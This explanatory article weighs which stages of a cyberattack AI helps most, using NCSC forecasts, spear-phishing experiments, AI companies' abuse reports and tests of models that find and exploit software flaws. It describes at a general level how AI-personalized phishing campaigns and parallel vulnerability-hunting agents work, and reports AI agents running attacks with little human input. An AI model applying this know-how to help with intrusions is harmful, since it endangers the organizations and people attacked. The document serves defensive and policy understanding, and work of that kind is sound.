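# Which stages of a cyberattack AI helps attackers with most

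## The stages of an attack and what governments have forecast

A cyberattack on an organization is usually an intrusion, in which someone gets into a computer network without permission, finds something valuable, and steals it, damages it or holds it for ransom. Security researchers call the steps of an intrusion stages and the whole sequence an attack chain. In the last few years attackers have begun to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and lately AI agents, which run software tools and decide from the results what to do next. Nearly everyone in the field agrees that this helps attackers, but they disagree about where it helps most. Some point to the start of the chain, where attackers study a target and trick its staff. Others point to finding and exploiting flaws in software, and still others think the bigger change is that AI can run most of the chain with little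 human work. The answer matters to a security team with a fixed budget, because training staff to spot fake messages doesn't protect a server that is missing a recent security fix.

### One attack, stage by stage

In a hypothetical ransomware attack, a gang targets a company that makes kitchen fittings and employs 400 people. Ransomware is malicious software that scrambles a victim's files, and the attackers sell the victim the key to unscramble them. The gang starts with reconnaissance, which means researching a target to find possible ways in. It looks for who works in accounts, which suppliers the company pays, and which of its systems can be reached from the internet. The next stage is social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, money or information. The most common form is phishing, which is done through messages. An employee in accounts answers an email that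 looks like it came from a supplier and gives away her password.

Her account gives access to very little, so the gang needs a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The code that uses it is an exploit. If no fix exists yet, the flaw is a zero-day. If the software's maker has disclosed the flaw and released a fix that some owners have not installed, it is a known vulnerability. The kitchen company has one on a server that nobody has updated since spring. Once the gang controls that server, it spreads to other machines in the same network (lateral movement) and copies customer records and contracts out of the network (exfiltration). Finally, it encrypts the files and leaves a note demanding a ransom. If the company can restore its files from backups, the gang can still threaten to publish the copied data.

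Real attacks often skip stages. An attacker who finds an unfixed flaw in an internet-facing system can skip phishing, and one who already has a working password may not need an exploit. According to official figures reported in *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), 88% of incidents at large UK organizations in the year to August 2026 started when attackers exploited public-facing applications, phished, misused valid accounts or exploited remote services. The figure covers attacks with and without AI. It also combines the four methods, so it doesn't show whether phishing or software flaws started more incidents.

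### Where AI helps most, and where help matters most

Uplift is the field's word for how much better, faster or cheaper an attacker does something with AI than with the tools they had before. Criminals had translation software, ready-made phishing kits and automatic scanners long before chatbots, so uplift includes only what AI adds to those tools. It can also differ between quality, speed and cost. A model that writes phishing emails no more convincing than a person's, at a thousandth of the cost, gives large uplift in cost and none in quality. A beginner may also gain enormously from AI and still be much worse than an expert.

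People often confuse the stage at which AI most changes the attacker's performance with the stage at which a change in performance most affects the whole attack. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the attack on the kitchen company takes 100 hours of work.

| Stage | Hours before AI | Reconnaissance and phishing ten times faster | Flaw stage ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
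| Reconnaissance | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Phishing | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Lateral movement | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Exfiltration | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 64 |

A tenfold gain in two stages saves 18 hours, while the same gain in one longer stage saves 36. Just doubling the speed of the flaw stage would bring the total to 80 hours, which saves more than the tenfold gain in the two shorter stages. Speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. So even if AI improves phishing more than any other stage, phishing may not be where AI matters most.

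The example overstates the importance of the flaw stage because it assumes that everything works the first time. Suppose only one company in twenty falls for the phishing. The gang now spends 20 hours on each of twenty companies to get into one, and then 80 hours on the rest of the attack, so a successful attack takes 480 hours on average. Making reconnaissance and phishing ten times faster cuts that to 120 hours, while making the flaw stage ten times faster cuts it only to 444. The higher failure rate alone reverses the ranking. Hours saved are also a poor measure for a beginner who cannot write an exploit however long he tries. AI that makes that stage possible helps him more than a speedup anywhere else. The most important stage therefore depends on who is attacking and what usually stops them.

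Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a testing method around the second question. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had cataloged. In each chain they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take so much time, money or skill that cheap AI help would change the total resources the attack requires. They then tested a model on 50 challenges from different parts of the chain. They reasoned that defenders should worry more about a middling score at a demanding stage than about a high score at a stage that was already easy.

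The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash from December 2024, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved about 40% of those in operational security (staying hidden), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance, and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that the models available at the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities on their own. Several generations of models have followed, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful. One limitation is that it identifies bottlenecks from past attacks, while AI might make other routes practical that attackers used to avoid because they took too much labor.

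### The NCSC's forecasts

The most complete public forecasts for each stage of an attack come from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC uses a fixed vocabulary shared by British intelligence analysts, in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" means 95% or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "likely" 55 to 75%. A "realistic possibility" is 40% to just under 50%. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35%, "highly unlikely" 10 to 20%, and a "remote chance" 5% or less. The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. Outsiders can easily misread the middle of the scale, since an event the NCSC calls "unlikely" has roughly a one in three chance of happening.

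In January 2024 the NCSC estimated how much AI would help attackers at each stage of an attack over the following two years (*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*). It divided attackers into three groups by skill and resources.

| Type of attacker | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Malware and exploits | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
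| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Capable states, firms that sell to states, organized crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Novices: less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base | No uplift | Uplift |

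The scale runs from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift," so "moderate uplift" is less than "uplift." The top grade appears once, for novices in social engineering. The NCSC reasoned that generative AI could already hold a convincing conversation with a victim and write lure documents without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. It expected AI to make existing techniques more efficient for lateral movement, exploit development and the search for vulnerabilities, but thought the work would still depend on human experts. Any limited gain there would highly likely go to attackers who were already skilled. The most capable states were a partial exception, since some of them might hold enough malware to train a specialized model.

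In the summary of its January 2024 assessment, the agency singled out reconnaissance and social engineering, but its own grades fit that summary only loosely. For both of the more skilled groups, it rated exfiltration above reconnaissance and level with social engineering, because a model that summarizes documents quickly can help attackers work out which files are worth stealing. People who cite the assessment for the view that AI mainly helps at the start of an attack tend to leave out the exfiltration ratings.

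The NCSC also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the two years. It warned that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits, so its forecasts in those two areas were the most exposed to faster progress.

Sixteen months later, the NCSC shifted its emphasis to vulnerability research and exploit development. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, forecast that the most significant AI development in cyber would highly likely come from this area. The agency judged that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and so increase the number of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed fixes. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would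 shrink it further. Its forecast for zero-days was narrower, with AI highly likely to improve discovery and exploitation for skilled groups able to adapt models or build their own for the purpose.

The NCSC had clearly changed its mind to some extent, since in 2024 it had expected only limited uplift in this kind of work. But the two papers also assess different things. The 2024 grades measure how much better attackers get at each stage, while the 2025 paper identifies the development with the largest consequences, which is closer to a measure of where an improvement most affects the whole attack. These positions are compatible, and the NCSC partly held both, since in 2025 it still listed social engineering, reconnaissance and the processing of stolen data among the things attackers were almost certainly already using AI for.

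A little more of the shift comes from where the line between stages is drawn. In 2024 the NCSC had already warned that AI would make it harder to fix known vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, because reconnaissance to identify vulnerable devices would become quicker and more precise. In 2025 it put the same problem under exploitation. Searching the internet for unpatched machines belongs to both stages, so two analysts who agree about everything that happens in an attack could still assign AI's benefit to different stages.

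In DeepMind's test, published two months before the NCSC's forecast, the model scored worst on exploitation. But the forecast ran to 2027, and a poor score in early 2025 was weak evidence of what AI would be able to do by then.

The NCSC was more cautious about automation. It judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely through 2027 and that skilled people would still have to be involved, but that those people would almost certainly keep experimenting with automating parts of the chain. "Unlikely" allowed for a roughly one in three chance. The forecast covered only attacks that were both advanced and fully automated, so an AI agent that ran most of an attack on a badly defended company would not prove it wrong.

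The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, was published in November 2026 and covers the period to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on November 3, gives forecasts for the same period. Constantin reported that the NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as power and water supply. The agency also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. These forecasts are about outcomes and users, and they don't correspond closely to the stages of an attack.

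The NCSC still explains the danger mainly by pointing to software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months because vulnerabilities that organizations have tolerated for too long "can now be discovered and exploited" at a new scale. Horne said AI had not invented new ways to attack. In a lecture in June, summarized in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he had already given a more specific forecast that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. This focus on known flaws means the NCSC is more worried about existing fixes that nobody has installed than about new zero-days.

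The NCSC still expects AI to make social engineering more efficient and larger in scale, along with ransomware and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*. In its chapter on AI in the review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency said attacks were highly likely to increase in speed, scale and efficiency, with attackers' goals mostly unchanged.

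In support of the November forecast, officials cited the surge of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, some of it with AI. But according to Martin, experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The surge therefore supports a claim about AI's ability to find flaws, but it is much weaker evidence that AI had helped attackers succeed more often. The NCSC also judged that defenders would keep a structural advantage because they own the systems under attack and can monitor and change them, provided they invest in doing so.

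### American agencies and the Five Eyes

US intelligence officials have mostly avoided ranking the stages. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate in March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said that AI would increasingly shape cyber operations, with attackers and defenders both using it for speed and effectiveness, but she did not name a stage. Her one example was an August 2025 extortion operation in which attackers used an AI tool against government, health, emergency and religious organizations. The example relates most closely to the theft and use of data, if to any stage. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that the assessment gives AI far more space than the 2024 and 2025 editions did and treats it as a factor in every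 other threat. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were more specific. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued on June 22, the heads of their cyber agencies warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They urged organizations to install fixes faster and did not mention phishing. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), tied the appeal directly to the ability of the most advanced models to identify and exploit vulnerabilities.

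By the end of the year, US cyber agencies were describing attacks already under way. On November 30, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself and that developers usually build for authorized security testing. Zurier (2026) reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that, according to CISA, attackers with these frameworks use the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster, against more organizations and along more routes. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, covers the whole attack chain, "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration," in campaigns since at least October. The FBI uses the term "super intelligence" because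 an executive order directs it to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence," as Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

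## The case for reconnaissance and social engineering

Some people think AI helps most at the start of an attack because writing a believable message to a stranger is close to what language models do best, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A criminal also needs little technical skill to use a model for this. He can read a phishing email and judge whether it would fool him, but he would need to understand exploits already to judge one.

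The view also rests on the claim that many break-ins start with a person. Its supporters point especially to spear phishing, or phishing written for one recipient. Barracuda Networks has estimated that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells email security, so it has an interest in a high number. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, the labor of researching each victim limited spear phishing, and AI can do that work for almost nothing.

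### Phishing experiments

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails on 101 volunteers, whom they recruited around universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of about 25. In the first group, which received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link. In the second, which received an email written by human experts, 54% clicked. The rate was also 54% in the third group, whose emails an AI system researched and wrote without help. In the fourth, where a person could correct the AI's work before it was sent, 56% clicked.

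The system found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. Each email cost about four cents. The researchers did the same research and writing by hand for four targets and took about 34 minutes on each.

With 25 people in a group, one person's click changes the rate by four percentage points. The experiment shows clearly that a tailored email gets more clicks than an ordinary scam, but a test this small might miss even a 20-point difference between AI and the experts in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The journal version, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

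A much larger experiment has since fixed some of these problems. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Given only an email address, their AI system searched the web for information about its owner and wrote a message tailored to that person. The system ran on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and use on their own machines.

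| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate | Cost of personalizing each email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% | 3 cents |
| Personalized by a human expert | 100 | 24.2% | 7 minutes of work |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% | None |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% | None |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate. That somewhat overstates the gain, because only employees with some public information online could get a personalized email, while most of the generic emails went to employees with none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information, and those people clicked between 3.3% and 7.6% of the time, depending on the email and on how much the AI had found about them. The gain over that baseline is closer to double. The third of employees with the most information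 online clicked on 6.3% of personalized emails, hardly more than on generic ones, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vaguer messages.

The two experiments had different results on quality. AI matched the experts in the first, but in the second, where the expert wrote to each person individually, its click rate was well under half the expert's. Stronger models would probably close some of that gap, since the small ones in the German study were far behind the best available in 2026. The overall rates are hard to compare because the volunteers expected marketing, while the university had warned its staff to expect phishing.

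The well-supported uplift is in cost, where the experiments agree that AI makes a very large difference. At three cents an email and a 10% click rate, a click costs the attacker about 30 cents. The German expert needed seven minutes for each email and got a click from roughly one in four, so each click took about half an hour of skilled work.

Neither experiment measured what happens after the click. A victim still has to type in a password or open a file, and a second login check or a locked-down computer can stop the attack there. Extra clicks also help an attacker less when he already gets plenty. If the 400 employees of the hypothetical kitchen company clicked at the rates in the table, a generic human-written email would bring the gang 16 clicks and AI-personalized emails would bring 40. The gang may need only one that works, so its chance of getting in rises by much less than the number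 of clicks. Personalization helps more against a small group. In an accounts team of five, the chance that at least one person clicks would rise from about 19% to 41%.

Email filters may not help much. In a separate check, the German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. A language model did better in another test. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, rate 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones, though 18 emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

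### Fraud without a break-in

Some crimes rely entirely on social engineering. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) and asked for confidential payments. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call and saw what looked like the CFO and several colleagues. They were all deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people's faces and voices. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25 million. Arup later said its internal systems had not been compromised.

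The fraudsters did not need to exploit a vulnerability, move through a network or exfiltrate data. In a theft like this, a tenfold improvement in deception is close to a tenfold improvement in the whole attack. This is the strongest case for the view that AI helps attackers most in the early stages.

Official figures suggest that fraud of this kind is still a small part of the total. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost to all the crimes in the report. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or a supplier to redirect a payment,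 accounted for $30 million, or 1% of the $3 billion the FBI recorded for that crime.

The true AI share is probably higher, since the victim of a well-written email usually can't tell whether a machine wrote it. However, some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program. A bigger problem is that investment fraud seldom involves breaking into a network, so most of the $893 million is much better evidence that AI helps swindlers than that it helps intruders.

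### What AI companies see attackers do

AI companies can examine what hackers ask their models to do. OpenAI and Microsoft published their first joint report in February 2024, after closing the accounts of five groups that they linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used the models to research targets and technologies, translate documents, fix scripts and draft phishing text. Microsoft had not yet seen any particularly novel technique, and OpenAI said its models offered only limited, incremental help beyond what tools without AI already provided.

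OpenAI still held much the same view 20 months later. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Chinese-speaking hackers who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. They used ChatGPT mostly to write phishing messages and to debug or modify their tools, and OpenAI judged that it gave them no new offensive capability. According to Scripps News, the company told reporters in October 2025 that every case it had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities."

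In 2026 OpenAI's published cases moved further from hacking. The February case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams, the targeting of individuals and covert propaganda. In August the company banned the accounts of a Cambodian scam operation that ran romance, investment and fake-police frauds, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The October cases were Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. All of these cases involve deception, but little of it is the first stage of an intrusion, as with most of the AI-related losses recorded by the FBI.

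Google's Threat Intelligence Group has a wider view because it watches for abuse of Gemini, Google's AI model, and also draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that companies hire to investigate break-ins. Google also sells security products and advice, so it benefits when customers take AI attacks seriously.

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. The November 2025 edition had already reported something slightly beyond time savings, malware that used AI to change its own behavior while running. The May 2026 edition has the most detail on reconnaissance. Attackers asked models to map the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies, along with the companies' outside partners, to write better phishing messages to people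 with valuable access. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked an AI model to find photos of the person using it. But the same edition also reported a new capability outside reconnaissance and social engineering, a zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI.

By September, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was telling people to assume that all attackers use AI in some way. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in less than six hours. The agents collected the credentials by automatically scanning other organizations' systems, so the theft didn't depend on fooling anybody.

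The November report went further. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) notes that Google had until then mostly described AI speeding up work that people still directed, such as writing phishing lures and code or summarizing stolen data. Google now described an attack in which AI found and exploited the flaws with no person involved. Over about a year, the company's account of what attackers gain shifted from the first stages of an attack toward the later ones.

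### What goes unseen

An AI company sees only the accounts on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. They can also avoid AI companies' services by running models themselves. Czybik and colleagues wrote their AI-personalized emails with models on their own machines, and ITPro reports that a group linked to China hosted its own model in hijacked cloud systems during a campaign against US medical facilities. Skilled groups are the most able to do this and have the most to hide. The hackers OpenAI catches are therefore probably less skilled than average, and their requests are a poor guide to what the best attackers do with AI.

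Deception is also easier for outsiders to notice. A phishing email has to reach a person, who may report it and mention how polished it was. Code that AI helped write runs out of sight and often carries no sign of AI's involvement. Both problems make social engineering look like a larger share of attackers' AI use than it is. At least one bias works in the other direction. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email and an honest one can differ only in the sender's intentions. A company reading its users' requests will therefore miss many of the phishing emails its model writes.

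Records of how attacks begin avoid some of these problems, since investigators start from the victim. The NCSC's latest figures are inconclusive because the 88% figure for large organizations doesn't separate phishing from the other three methods. Even a separate figure could miss some phishing, because an attacker who misuses a valid account may have got the password by phishing for it, buying it or scanning for it, as in the six-hour campaign. Constantin adds that most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods, including known flaws, stolen credentials and social engineering.

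The UK government's survey found that phishing was the most common attack on businesses, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026). In the survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, but that figure includes businesses that only received attempts, and it had barely changed from the year before. It can't show whether AI made phishing more successful.

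Supporters of the view reply that these records, despite their gaps, are better evidence of harm than laboratory tests. A model that exploits a flaw in a test usually faces no defenders, and nobody risks prison if it fails. Real attackers choose tools that make money, and for several years they kept choosing AI for research and persuasion. This is a good argument about past harm. Arup lost $25 million at a time when language models were still poor at exploiting software.

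But how often attackers use AI for a task is a weak measure of how much it helps them. Google found that attackers, like other users, use models most often for research and troubleshooting, and many of those uses may save only a few minutes. Reports of attackers' AI use also lag behind what the models can do, because investigators publish months after an attack and attackers take time to adopt new tools. The pattern that OpenAI and Microsoft described in 2024 reflects the models available then. Anyone who prefers observed use to laboratory tests also has to consider Google's 2026 observations, many of which involved software flaws and automation.

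## The case for finding and exploiting software flaws

Breach records partly support the view that software flaws matter more than phishing. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that attackers most often got in by exploiting a vulnerability, which they did in 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). Tenable sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and supplied some of the data. The figure covers attacks with and without AI, so it shows only that attackers depend heavily on this stage.

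Finding and exploiting software flaws has also been expensive. Aybars Tuncdogan writes in RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* that an exploit for a zero-day in a web browser can cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. Specialists often needed months or years to find such a flaw and make it usable. This fits the definition of a bottleneck in DeepMind's testing method, so cheap AI help with this work could change the cost of a whole attack.

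### Why this stage suits AI

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of code as well as prose, and a model can often test its predictions about code. For example, it can run a program to check whether a certain input breaks it, whereas the writer of a phishing email has to wait to see whether the recipient clicks.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic concentrated on memory errors because existing tools can automatically check whether a reported error is real. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in the Firefox browser turned out to be real. Other flaws are harder to confirm. A login page that lets in the wrong person may never crash, so someone has to decide whether its behavior was a mistake.

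Automatic checking also means that nobody has to read the failed runs, so an attacker can make many attempts with little extra effort. If one run has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, and 500 runs have a 99% chance.

Finding a flaw is different from exploiting it. A crash shows that something is wrong, but an attacker usually wants access or control, and modern browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection against that. Many flaws never become working exploits. For a while, the best models were good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. Such models help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix a flaw without building an exploit.

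### Finding flaws

In 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that only attackers had known about.

In August 2025, seven teams' systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The systems searched real software in which the organizers had planted flaws. They found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

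A single researcher could also get results, though less reliably. In May 2025 Sean Heelan described testing OpenAI's o3 model on part of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In 100 runs on a flaw he had already found by hand, o3 spotted it 8 times and produced 28 false alarms. When he gave it more code, o3 found that flaw only once in 100 runs, but it also reported a new flaw that turned out to be real. Because o3 read the code without running it, Heelan had to sort the real flaws from the false alarms himself.

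In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too capable at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could fix their software first. Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of the model in parallel, each focused on a different file, and had another copy filter out trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

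By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Critics doubt some of these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on which vulnerabilities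 attackers exploit. His comparison is a good reason to discount the count of serious flaws, perhaps by almost half, but a weaker reason to doubt that the flaws exist. Outside security firms have confirmed about 94% of the findings they reviewed, although some maintainers apply a stricter test. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, saying they were not vulnerabilities.

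### Building exploits

The academic argument over exploits began with GPT-4. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. Given the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%), although it still identified the right flaw in about a third of cases. The other models and standard scanning tools tested exploited none.

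Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, replied that the result showed little new skill. The agent could search the web, where people had already published exploit code or detailed explanations for flaws like these, many of them simple to use. GPT-4 might have been finding and following those instructions. That would still save an attacker some time, but it is a much more limited ability than readers might infer from the 87% figure.

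Later tests mostly supported Rohlf's view of 2024 models. CVE-Bench, published in 2025 by some of the same research group, contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best agent exploited at most 13% of them. CyberGym contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, a model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, so a high score doesn't show that the model can take control of a system. Scores rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Rohlf's objection may also apply to these scores, because the flaws are old and a model could have seen the answers in training.

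Newly discovered flaws avoid that problem because nobody has published an exploit for the model to copy. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

The clearest comparison between models uses flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The exploits were less dangerous than that number might suggest, because the test covered the engine rather than the complete browser and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version. These limits do not easily explain the size of the increase, though.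 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws.

Even so, the model didn't always succeed. It failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in software that cloud providers use to isolate customers from one another. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to exploit.

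Anthropic can limit who uses Mythos Preview, but nobody can do the same for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for partial progress toward an exploit (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the last step, running code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

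For an ordinary criminal, the difference may be smaller. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, but Kimi K3 attempted the exploits with its safeguards on. The AI Security Institute also found that the gap in cyber skills between open-weight and closed models shrank during 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), but that doesn't change the copies of K3 that people already have.

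There is much less evidence from real attacks. The clearest case is still the zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports, based on VulnCheck's data, that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find. Researchers had found and disclosed these flaws, so attackers may have learned of them from the announcements rather than finding them with AI.

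Public exploit code is also a poor guide. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, describes reviewing more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, close to the total for all of 2025. Fake AI-written exploits had become common for prominent flaws, and many of the collections his team rejected contained no exploit code.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

There is a good argument that AI helps defenders more than attackers at finding software flaws, which would shift the offense–defense balance toward defense. Defenders can search their own code before they release it, and no attacker can exploit a flaw that has already been fixed. Carlini and colleagues compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool.

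The NCSC agrees that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders." The British government has started using AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Martin reports that the government planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot but expanded it into live government systems, where the project found hundreds of potential security problems.

A flaw stays dangerous until someone has confirmed and reported it, then written and installed a fix. AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than these later steps. Anthropic's (2026) figures from its scans of open-source software show where unfinished work accumulates.

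| Stage of the work | Flaws by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

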